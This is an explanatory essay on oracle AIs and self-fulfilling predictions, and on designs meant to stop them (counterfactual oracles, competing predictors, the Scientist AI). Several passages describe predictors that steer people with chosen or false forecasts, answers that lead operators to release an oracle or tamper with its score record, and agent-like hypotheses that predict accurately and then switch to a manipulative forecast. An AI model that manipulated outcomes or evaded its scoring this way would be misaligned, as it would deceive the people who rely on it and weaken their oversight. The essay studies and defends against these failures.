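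In a 2012 online discussion of oracle AI, one participant argued that checking forecasts for consistency is enough to create a preference. Suppose the oracle rejects the report "X happens" because printing it would prevent X, and keeps "Y happens" because printing it would lead to Y. The oracle then behaves as if it preferred Y to X. The reply was that an oracle ranks futures only by how probable they are, while an agent also weighs how useful they are. This distinction is clear when the probabilities don't depend on what the oracle prints. When they do, X may be likelier if the oracle prints nothing and Y likelier if it prints "Y happens", so ranking futures by probability doesn't settle what to print.

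A filter that passes only self-consistent predictions can do harm by itself, because it blocks any warning that would prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a train will crash unless the railway stops it, and the railway would stop it if it read a forecast of the crash. "The train will crash" fails the consistency check because the railway would then stop the train. "The train will arrive safely" also fails, because nobody would stop the train and it would crash. But the check can pass a forecast of a crash that nobody can prevent, or of a bank run that the forecast itself causes.

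### The perverse donors

Stuart Armstrong, an early writer on oracle AI, showed in 2019 that accuracy has little to do with good outcomes. In his example, a rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the donation. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the charity predicted.

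If a donor always gives £1 less than a charity predicts, a prediction of £1,000,000 brings in £999,999. The only accurate prediction is zero, because the donor can't give less than nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

For most predictions, the two donors' responses differ by only £2, but the accurate predictions differ by £2,000,000. Whatever the amount of the original cheque, the charity would get nothing from one donor and the full £2,000,000 from the other. If the donor who gives nothing could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. Changing the £1 to a penny would not change any of these accurate predictions.

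Allowing small errors doesn't help. If a prediction only has to be within £1 of the donation, every amount from zero to £2,000,000 qualifies, so accuracy no longer rules any out. Accuracy puts no limit on how bad the result can be because it depends only on the gap between the donation and the prediction, not on what the charity needs or what the donor would have given without a prediction.

Armstrong considers such donors implausible. Large donations usually come from long deliberation among several people, and a forecast doesn't move them much. He expects real self-confirming predictions, for instance in politics, to occur mostly where events could easily have gone either way. But he makes an exception for predictions that give people a new idea. Suppose the owner of a company worth £1 million, with a yearly profit of £100,000, asks a trusted AI to predict next year's profit:

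- The AI answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero.
- The AI answers £10 million. The owner searches for anything that could make so much money, finds one very risky project, cancels the others and puts everything into it. With the extra funding, it succeeds.
- The AI answers £192,116,518,914.20. If the owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and replaces each number with a letter of the alphabet, they spell "SUPERINT". The owner builds a superintelligence, which makes exactly that profit.

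The third case is deliberately outlandish, but closing a company after a bleak forecast is easy to imagine. An oracle that maximises a proper scoring rule would also score well by making that forecast, because the profit of a closed company is very easy to predict.

### An accurate model that harms patients

A self-consistent prediction can do harm in an ordinary setting, even when it is the only self-consistent prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours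 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

An invented example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive if treated and 20% if not. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, and survival in the fast-growing group drops to 20%. Doctors often judge such a model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. This figure rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

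If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now exactly right. Under the 50% rule this is the only accurate forecast, so the oracle can't do harm by choosing between accurate forecasts. If the hospital treated everyone above 30%, there would be two accurate forecasts. A forecast of 40% would lead to treatment and 40% survival, and a forecast of 20% would lead to no treatment and 20% survival.

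van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such harmful models exist under simple conditions. In simulations, they also found them at ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with a rise of more than 0.1 in the ranking measure. The reverse can happen too. If doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack and the drug works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, and the model appears to get worse. van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing about the patients' outcomes and was therefore useless for deciding on treatment. For a medical forecaster, staying accurate can be a bad sign.

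### How much room does consistency leave?

One can measure in bits how much choice consistency leaves to the selection rule. Suppose an oracle can give 2^100 different messages, so specifying one takes 100 bits. If people's reactions make only two of these messages consistent, consistency fixes 99 bits and the selection rule determines the last one. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post by nostalgebraist, gives this example to show that a consistent message can still contain a lot of information.

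In general, if K messages are consistent, the selection rule controls log₂ K bits. With 2^60 consistent messages it controls 60 bits, enough to spell out any 12 letters of the alphabet. If readers always do as announced, all 2^100 messages are consistent, and the selection rule controls all 100 bits. (An oracle with a short list of permitted answers can't leave that much room.)

The stakes can be high even when the oracle chooses only a few bits, since a single bit can decide whether a bank fails. Over time, an oracle that answers 1,000 questions, each with two consistent answers, makes 1,000 binary choices, which together could move events much further than any one of them.

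Bengio and colleagues point out that the training objective also leaves the answer open when a question is conditioned on something impossible. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so every answer fits the objective equally well, and a hidden process inside the AI could pick whichever answer had the effect it favoured.

Sometimes only one distribution of predictions is self-consistent, and it carries no information. Suppose an oracle announces whether a player will choose rock, paper or scissors, and the player always chooses the move that beats the announced one. The player answers "rock" with paper, "paper" with scissors, and "scissors" with rock, so the announcements match the player's moves in distribution only if the oracle announces each move a third of the time. Nobody can use these announcements to steer the player, but they are random and always wrong.

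One part of an answer can be random while another part is chosen. Suppose a gambler asks an oracle which of two casinos he will visit and which number he will bet on. He goes to whichever casino the oracle names, but always bets on the number after the one it names. The prediction is self-consistent only if the announced number is random, but the selection rule still determines which casino he visits.

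### Futures in which the oracle no longer matters

As Aaronson has noted, following a suggestion by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, a time loop might avoid a hard computation because its computer breaks down. Predictors have their own versions of such spurious fixed points:

- **People ignore the oracle.** An answer that looks like nonsense leads readers to carry on as they would have done anyway. If the nonsense happens to contain a correct description of what they do, it is consistent.
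- **The oracle breaks.** If the oracle predicts that tomorrow's record will read "system error", and the operators respond by shutting it down and logging a system error, the prediction was right.
- **Someone tampers with the record.** An answer may persuade an employee to enter the predicted figure instead of the true one. If the oracle's score depends on the record, the prediction counts as accurate.

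These futures become more likely to be selected when the intended task is hard. Suppose some experimenters promise to test whichever setting of 20 switches the oracle announces, and only one of the roughly one million settings works. The oracle drafts announcements, simulates what would follow each one, and discards those that would not come true, as in postselection. It drafts "you will cancel the test" once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise drafts a prediction that a randomly chosen setting will work. If 60% of experimenters would cancel after reading that prediction of a cancellation, about 99.8% of the surviving drafts predict one. Only about 0.2% name the working setting, although that announcement would come true every time.

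The analogy with time loops fails because a real loop would constrain events themselves, which could make the oracle's breakdown more likely without anyone causing it. An oracle can only search through possible answers, so it can reach a future in which it has broken down only if that future was coming anyway or if some answer would lead people to bring it about.

Alexey Turchin takes the time-travel version much further in openly speculative work. He starts from the principle that events leading to a time-travel paradox have zero probability. He suggests that the simplest way to satisfy this principle might be a global catastrophe that stops every civilisation before it can build a time machine. He also argues that time loops would favour catastrophic histories because catastrophes destroy records. In one of his examples, people send the past a plate inscribed "Don't create time machines",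 but the word "don't" breaks off. The recipients build a time machine and then send back the same warning. Such a loop is more likely in worlds with more wars and earthquakes, because more plates break.

Turchin's scenarios do not apply directly to an oracle AI, because no physical law forces its predictions to be consistent. But a search for consistent predictions could share a feature of those scenarios. People usually falsify a forecast by reacting to it, so a forecast is less likely to be falsified if it describes a future in which they can no longer react.

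### Hypotheses that behave like agents

So far the oracle has had no goals, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that goals could enter through the hypotheses a predictor considers. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A short program could describe the physical laws of a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that someone elsewhere is using such a predictor to make important decisions. They could run accurate simulations of that person's world and change what happens in them at critical moments. The predictor would give some weight to the possibility that its data come from one of these simulations, so its forecasts at those moments would partly reflect what the beings want.

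Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, connects this to self-fulfilling prophecies. A hypothesis that behaves like an agent could predict correctly for a long time, so the predictor would keep giving it weight. At a chosen moment, it could switch to a prediction meant to have irreversible effects. The predictor would lower the hypothesis's weight if that prediction turned out wrong, though perhaps too late, and would raise it if the prediction was self-fulfilling.

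Bengio and colleagues reply that agents take many bits to describe. Each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. They add that a hypothesis that uses computing power for long-term plans has less left for accurate predictions, although they want more research on this threat.

A calculation shows how much the first penalty matters. Suppose a predictor draws one hypothesis at random each day, in proportion to its weight, and publishes that hypothesis's forecast. An honest hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of an agent-like one, and this ratio stays the same as long as both make the same predictions. Then the agent-like hypothesis predicts with certainty an event that would happen only if the predictor announced it. In 1,024 cases out of 1,025, the predictor publishes the honest forecast instead, the event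 doesn't happen, and the agent-like hypothesis loses all its weight.

In the remaining case, the event does happen. If the honest hypothesis gave it a 1% chance, the odds shift a hundredfold toward the agent-like hypothesis, which now has about a tenth of the honest one's weight. Another such success would give it ten times the honest one's weight. The attack is therefore very unlikely to succeed if an honest hypothesis of similar length predicts equally well, but it becomes a serious threat if the honest explanation of the data is much longer than the agent-like one.

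Christiano's argument gives a reason why that might happen. Nobody has to write the agents into the hypothesis, because they evolve from simple laws. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* accepts that this is not obviously flawed, and adds that Solomonoff induction is vulnerable because it doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. But the post also lists many conditions, including that the simple universe produces intelligent life fairly early, and that the beings care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against them. The post's guess is that Solomonoff induction probably isn't malign in practice.

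Nostalgebraist objects that no ordinary computer can run Solomonoff induction, so beings inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour hypotheses that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it gives an answer is extremely slow. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post responds that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can often guess what will impress it without building a copy of the government. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* also argues that the danger doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction, and that a more general argument about manipulated oracles can replace the one based on it.

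These arguments are about idealised predictors that weigh explicit hypotheses. Trained neural networks may not work that way, and no one has tested a prediction about them drawn from this dispute.

### Weak influence and limited search

If people damp forecasts instead of amplifying them, there is only one fixed point. It is close to what would have happened without a forecast, provided that announcing that outcome would barely change it and the damping isn't extremely weak. Suppose Armstrong's donor takes a weighted average of the original cheque and the charity's prediction, then subtracts £1. If the prediction has weight k, the accurate prediction is £1,000,000 minus £1/(1 − k). With k at 0.5, the charity gets £999,998. With k at 0.999, it still gets £999,000. The donation falls to zero only when k reaches 0.999999. The disaster in the original example therefore depends on a donor who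 bases the donation almost entirely on the prediction.

This is a strong reply for most everyday questions. It doesn't cover the cancer patients, since the only accurate forecast can still be harmful. It also doesn't cover an oracle that maximises its score, because such an oracle can exaggerate even when there is only one fixed point.

Another reply is that an oracle may never find the exotic answers. A program that has only extrapolated share prices is unlikely to hit on a number that persuades someone to build a superintelligence, and even a capable system can't search through all possible messages. Armstrong agrees that this is a practical barrier for many designs, but he worries that the oracle could get past it gradually. Ordinary forecasts also change behaviour a little, so an oracle that learns which of them come true most reliably is learning how people respond to it. Harmful fixed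 points also needn't be exotic. Repeated refitting finds the bank's forecast of 90%, for example, without any search for manipulative messages.

Many questions are also barely performative. No forecast changes tomorrow's temperature, and few people change their plans because of a typical forecast of next year's exports. But a forecast's influence also depends on its audience. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* expects the social influence of AI forecasts to grow as they become more accurate, and calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers can test whether a particular task is performative by intervening on the predictions and checking whether the outcomes change, as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes.

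### Evidence from experiments

Experiments show that supposed AI predictions can change what people do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

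In the largest study, with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random device had filled the box. The AI's supposed prediction changed their choices even though they didn't know what it was. The effect isn't limited to AI. In a separate study with everyday scenarios, human experts' predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

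In a further study, 201 people made the choice five times, with feedback after each round. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of the participants and "both boxes" for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, the prediction also determined whether Box B held money, so people in that group kept finding it empty, which gave them an ordinary reason to take Box A as well.

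The "AI" in these experiments followed a fixed script and was not a real predictor, so it couldn't learn from people's reactions or choose among predictions. The experiments show that predictions can influence people's behavior, as the harm argument assumes, but don't test whether an oracle would use that influence.

Conversations with real language models can also change what people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who discussed finance with a model were more likely to reverse a belief and to commit money than participants who used flip cards. Whether the experimenters had steered the model made no significant difference to either effect. This is evidence about persuasion in conversation, where a model can use many more words than a forecaster who publishes a number.

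As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which an AI forecaster learned to exploit its own influence on outcomes, or chose one self-fulfilling forecast over another because of its effects. Such an experiment would need a real audience that reacts to the forecasts, at least two accurate answers, and training that rewards the model after the audience has reacted.

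## Can a predictor be asked about a world that never hears its answer?

A forecast can change events only if somebody reads it. Designers could therefore ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, and score it only when nobody did. Its answer would then not affect the outcome, so it could not raise its score by influencing events and would have no fixed points to choose from. The difficulty is that people want to read the forecasts, and the oracle would be scored only on the ones they don't read.

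### Scoring only the erased answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design of this kind, the *counterfactual oracle*. They assume the worst about the AI. It is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. Each round has five steps:

1. People ask about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
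2. The oracle answers.
3. A random draw occasionally erases the answer, say in one round out of 100.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability that its answer is erased times its expected score when that happens. The outcome can't depend on an erased answer, so the honest forecast scores best.

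Suppose that runs on the bank happen on 20% of days without a forecast. An oracle scored on every day could average 0.892 points under the quadratic rule by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, because depositors who read that forecast nearly always start one. On erased days nobody reads the forecast, so runs still happen 20% of the time. A forecast of 100% then averages −0.6 points, while an honest forecast of 20% averages 0.68.

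The argument also requires that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring system and that it optimizes only its score in the current round. An oracle that also optimized later scores could use an answer that people do read to make later outcomes easier to predict.

Armstrong simulated the design with the same reaction function that had driven a naive averaging learner to 4 or −5. He also added a cheating answer near 2.5, to represent an output that hacks the set-up or tricks a person so that the outcome matches the prediction exactly. An oracle that tried 101 possible answers and was scored every round found the cheating answer and gave only that answer from then on.

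For the counterfactual oracle, each round had a 10% chance of erasure, in which case the public saw 0 instead of the oracle's announcement. The oracle announced the average of the outcomes it had seen on erased rounds. Outcomes average 1 when the public sees 0, so the announcement quickly settled at 1. The cheat of announcing 2.5 didn't help, because the public never saw that announcement on a scored round. But when the public does see an announcement of 1, the average outcome is 2.

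Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased rounds but not on the rounds that people read. (A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.)

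### A forecast for a world the reader has left

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows the premise "I never learn this answer" is false, and knew it when asking. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. In his numerical version of the startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, but only 31% if the founder and her investors read "40%".

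The answer can still be useful if people's reactions don't change the outcome much. The perverse donor who gives £1 less than the charity predicts had already written a cheque for £1,000,000. A counterfactual oracle predicts that amount, and the charity receives £999,999, which is £1 less. The only self-consistent prediction would have left the charity with nothing. For the bank, publishing 20% leads to runs on 15.8% of days, a noticeable but not disastrous error.

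Some decisions need only a ranking of the options. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer on a list is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. In their experiment, each company's profit is 30% above its published forecast, so an investor who compares the forecasts still picks the most profitable company.

Warnings are the clearest case for asking about a world where nobody reads the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose a train will crash unless the railway stops it. A filter for self-consistency blocks the warning, because the railway would act on it and make it false. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were erased unread, so it predicts the crash, and the railway can then prevent it.

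Heitzig's objection still applies when the main uncertainty is how the reader will respond. A founder deciding whether to show investors a forecast needs to know what they will do after reading it. The counterfactual answer gives her only a baseline, so she has to work out for herself how showing them the forecast would change the outcome.

### What happens on erased rounds

The quality of the answers people read depends on what happens when an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Depositors used to a daily forecast might also take a blank space in the newspaper as a bad sign, and the oracle would then learn to predict their reaction to it.

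Rare erasures make learning slow. With one question a day and erasures on 1% of days, an oracle needs about 27 years to collect 100 scored answers. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to under three years, but readers lose about one answer in ten.

Very rare erasures can also cause the same problem that improbable observations cause for conditioned predictors. Suppose the random draw erases the answer in one round in a million, while hackers trigger a false erasure in one round in 100,000. Hackers then cause about 91% of erasures, so the best-scoring answer describes a world in which hackers have broken in.

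*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But then there are no erased rounds to use for checking whether the model correctly describes a world where no one reads the answer.

Other oracles can restore the loop. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the question again after an erasure.

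Competitors might not follow that rule. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle with a separate 1% draw, and depositors react to either paper's forecast in the same way. On 99% of the days when the first paper's forecast is erased, depositors can still read the second paper's. Each oracle therefore learns how depositors react to the other's forecasts. If both start at 20%, their forecasts drift towards 10%, the fixed point that either would have reached by repeatedly printing the last true figure. A shared draw that erases both forecasts would prevent this, but the newspapers would have to agree on it.

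Erasing the answer also does not stop an oracle from passing on messages written by others. Suppose people ask an oracle for the text of next year's most-read web page, and a dangerous AI would write that page in the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer. An accurate oracle would then deliver that AI's message a year early, even if the oracle had no motive of its own. Narrow questions about the near future carry less of this risk than requests for long texts.

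### Predicting the result of each action

People can ask what would follow from each action they might take after reading the forecast, instead of imagining that nobody reads it. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50%, and distancing is certain to prevent them. No single forecast can then be right. But as Boeken and colleagues point out, the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever policy the government chooses.

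This works only if the listed actions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If he hasn't said what he would order, a low prediction could lead him to choose a cheap dish, which he then doesn't enjoy. The remedy is to describe actions in more detail. Hudson shows that searching 1,000 possible actions by repeatedly halving the list takes only about ten comparisons.

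Conditional forecasts give the predictor a new way to raise its expected score, by steering the choice. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor uses whichever has the better forecast. If the predictor is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If it instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody tries A, and the honest forecast for B has a higher expected score, −0.562, because the result of B is easier to predict.

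The example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which are good.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero. The doctor follows an "optimistic" rule, believing the most favourable forecast for each treatment and choosing the treatment that then looks best. With two predictors, the payments work out as follows:

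| Reports (honest unless stated) | Treatment chosen | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| First claims that A cures 20% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| First claims that B cures 60% | B | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| Both claim that A cures 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors are honest, neither would gain by switching the doctor to B, because the switch would raise both of their scores equally. The joint lie in the last row isn't stable, because either predictor could make the doctor choose A by reporting the truth about it, and would then gain 0.223 while the other lost.

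Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. Predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but no strict incentive to be accurate about them either. The decision-maker can create a strict incentive for accuracy by occasionally choosing at random among acceptable actions. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so ordinary training is unlikely to create the same incentive by accident.

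The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action. An example shows why this matters. Suppose the doctor averages the two forecasts, a rule that Hudson proves is also safe for two equally informed predictors when the decision-maker has standard preferences. Both predictors know that A cures 50% of patients, but only the first knows that B cures 25%, while the second believes 40%. If both report what they believe, the doctor chooses A and each scores zero. If the first instead claims that A cures 10%, the averages are 30% for A and 32.5% for B, so the doctor chooses B. The first predictor gains 0.05 by steering the doctor to the worse treatment, because it knows more about B than the second does.

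That lie fails under the optimistic rule, because the doctor would believe the second predictor's 50% for A. But if the second predictor honestly believed that B cured 60%, the doctor would choose B. The first predictor could prevent this only by claiming that A cured more than 60%. It has no incentive to, because it gains 0.253 if it reports honestly and the doctor chooses B, and it would lose by exaggerating about A.

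Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecasts best matched those preferences. The training calculation included the effect of each forecast on that choice, to reward steering as directly as possible.

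Models trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's satisfaction stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both measures kept rising. Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to steer. Making two different predictions from the same model compete removed the steering faster and more fully than cutting the reward for it. Both competitors were versions of one model, so the experiment is weak evidence about rivals with very different information.

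### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed the *Scientist AI* in 2025 as a system that explains the world without acting in it, and the nonprofit LawZero is now developing it. Its predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given other statements and a fixed collection of data, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue text.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A first step, *contextualisation*, labels each item in the data as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or a record that someone said something. For example, a group's claim on a web page that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that the group made this claim on a certain date. The predictor has to infer separately whether the Earth is flat.

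The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability you get by starting with a broad set of hypotheses and reweighting them by how well they explain the data. Suppose 1% of banks are insolvent, and a blogger reports insolvency at 60% of insolvent banks and 2% of solvent ones. If the blogger reports that a bank is insolvent, the posterior probability that it is insolvent is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0198), or about 23%, whereas a system that imitated the blogger would call it insolvent.

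The Scientist AI doesn't have to assume that nobody hears its answer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain that the predictor is trained to estimate how likely an event would be if it output some number q, for many values of q, whatever it would really have answered. For the bank, it would learn the reaction function, in which a forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, 90% leads to 90%, and so on, without selecting one of the forecasts.

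Each of these questions treats the output as an *intervention*, as if someone had set the published number by hand. Otherwise the predictor might treat a published 90% as evidence that it had discovered something wrong with the bank. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a number that remains correct once published. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

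The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system publishes a number with the chance if it publishes nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a bank run, with a 20% chance if the system publishes nothing. Publishing 90% raises the log-odds by 3.58, publishing 60% raises them by 1.79, and publishing 10% lowers them. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the first two forecasts and allow the third.

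### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its published answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on events that the predictor's own forecasts have influenced, as well as choosing among finished models by their accuracy in use. A company that chose this way could end up keeping the one forecaster in ten that always predicts a bank run. Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, recorded like any other observations.

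They also define invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If a relabelling of possible futures leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, training must proceed in the same way after it, so training can't favour one future over its equally likely counterpart.

One of their examples involves a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker. For example, it could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever the marker was to the right.

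Swapping left and right is one of the allowed relabellings. A predictor that respects this symmetry and forecasts a 75% chance of a step right at +5 must forecast a 25% chance of a step right at −5. That pushes the marker away from +10, so the predictor can't steer it there from both sides of 0. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The ideal posterior is exactly symmetric, but a trained predictor may not be, because its errors can be uneven.

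### The safety bound

Even training that doesn't reward harmful influence could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They group all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal posterior, and define two quantities:

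- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. Within each band the probability is at most C × R by definition, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

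The case for safety therefore rests on the reasons to think C and R are small. C should be small because training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors. R should be small because the harms they consider generally require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to pass 100 harmful messages to each. If 1% of predictors made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share of predictors would be 10^(−20,000).

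Bengio and colleagues say this calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the size of R depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 had it, R would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Tests could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but couldn't prove that it is high enough.

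The argument applies less well to harm from one self-fulfilling forecast than to a long campaign of manipulation, because a single forecast of 90% might start a bank run if the guardrail failed once. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. It covers one predictor at a time, so it doesn't address the two newspapers whose oracles learn from each other.

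The ideal posterior must also be safe to use. If it gave substantial weight to Christiano's agent-like hypotheses, a predictor that matched it perfectly would have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues assume that a broad, neutral starting distribution gives such hypotheses little weight.

### What must carry over from training

All three designs remove a reward for influence, but a model could still start to use its influence once people read its answers, as could a forecaster trained only on past events. A counterfactual oracle might learn, as intended, to predict what happens when nobody reads the answer, or it might learn to make its answer match whatever happens. Both procedures give the same forecasts on erased rounds.

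Continuing to erase some answers provides some protection. If the oracle can't foresee which answers will be erased, a forecast it distorts to influence readers will sometimes be erased and scored, and training will then push against the distortion. A company that stopped erasing answers once the oracle seemed reliable would lose this protection and depend entirely on the oracle having learned the intended procedure.

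Hudson's method requires predictors that keep competing in situations unlike those in training. Two copies of one model might stop competing if they had developed any goal besides improving their relative scores, such as making the world easier for both of them to predict. The theorem doesn't cover such predictors, because it assumes each one maximises its own payment.

The Scientist AI's predictor has to extend the meaning of "this is true" from measurements and proofs to subjects where its data contain little but people's claims. It also has to predict reactions to forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. They also assume that the same causes will operate in the future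 as in the past.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that these extensions are correct, because it measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, not by what really happens. If the data contain no sign that depositors would panic at a forecast of 90%, even a perfect copy of the posterior could allow that forecast.

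## Can the predictor be denied the choice among consistent answers?

A counterfactual oracle is safe because nobody reads the answers on which it is scored. Heitzig's 2026 proposal instead lets people read the answers and react to them, and removes only the oracle's choice among answers that would each come true. The oracle publishes a set of probabilities, such as "10% to 30%", determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance.

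### What the set has to satisfy

Let f(C) be the probability of a bank run after the newspaper publishes the set C. A set with one number works like an ordinary forecast. The empty set stands for publishing nothing, and the probability of a run in that case is the *baseline*. Assume that the baseline is 30% and that depositors treat a range like its midpoint, so "10% to 30%" has the same effect as "20%".

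If we require only that f(C) lie somewhere in C, almost anything passes. "0% to 100%" passes for every audience. "5% to 15%" passes because depositors treat it as 10%, which leads to a 10% chance of a run. "85% to 95%" passes for the same reason and makes a run nine times as likely, so the oracle can still choose between a low and a high chance of a run.

Heitzig's condition, *strong self-consistency*, is much stricter:

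C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

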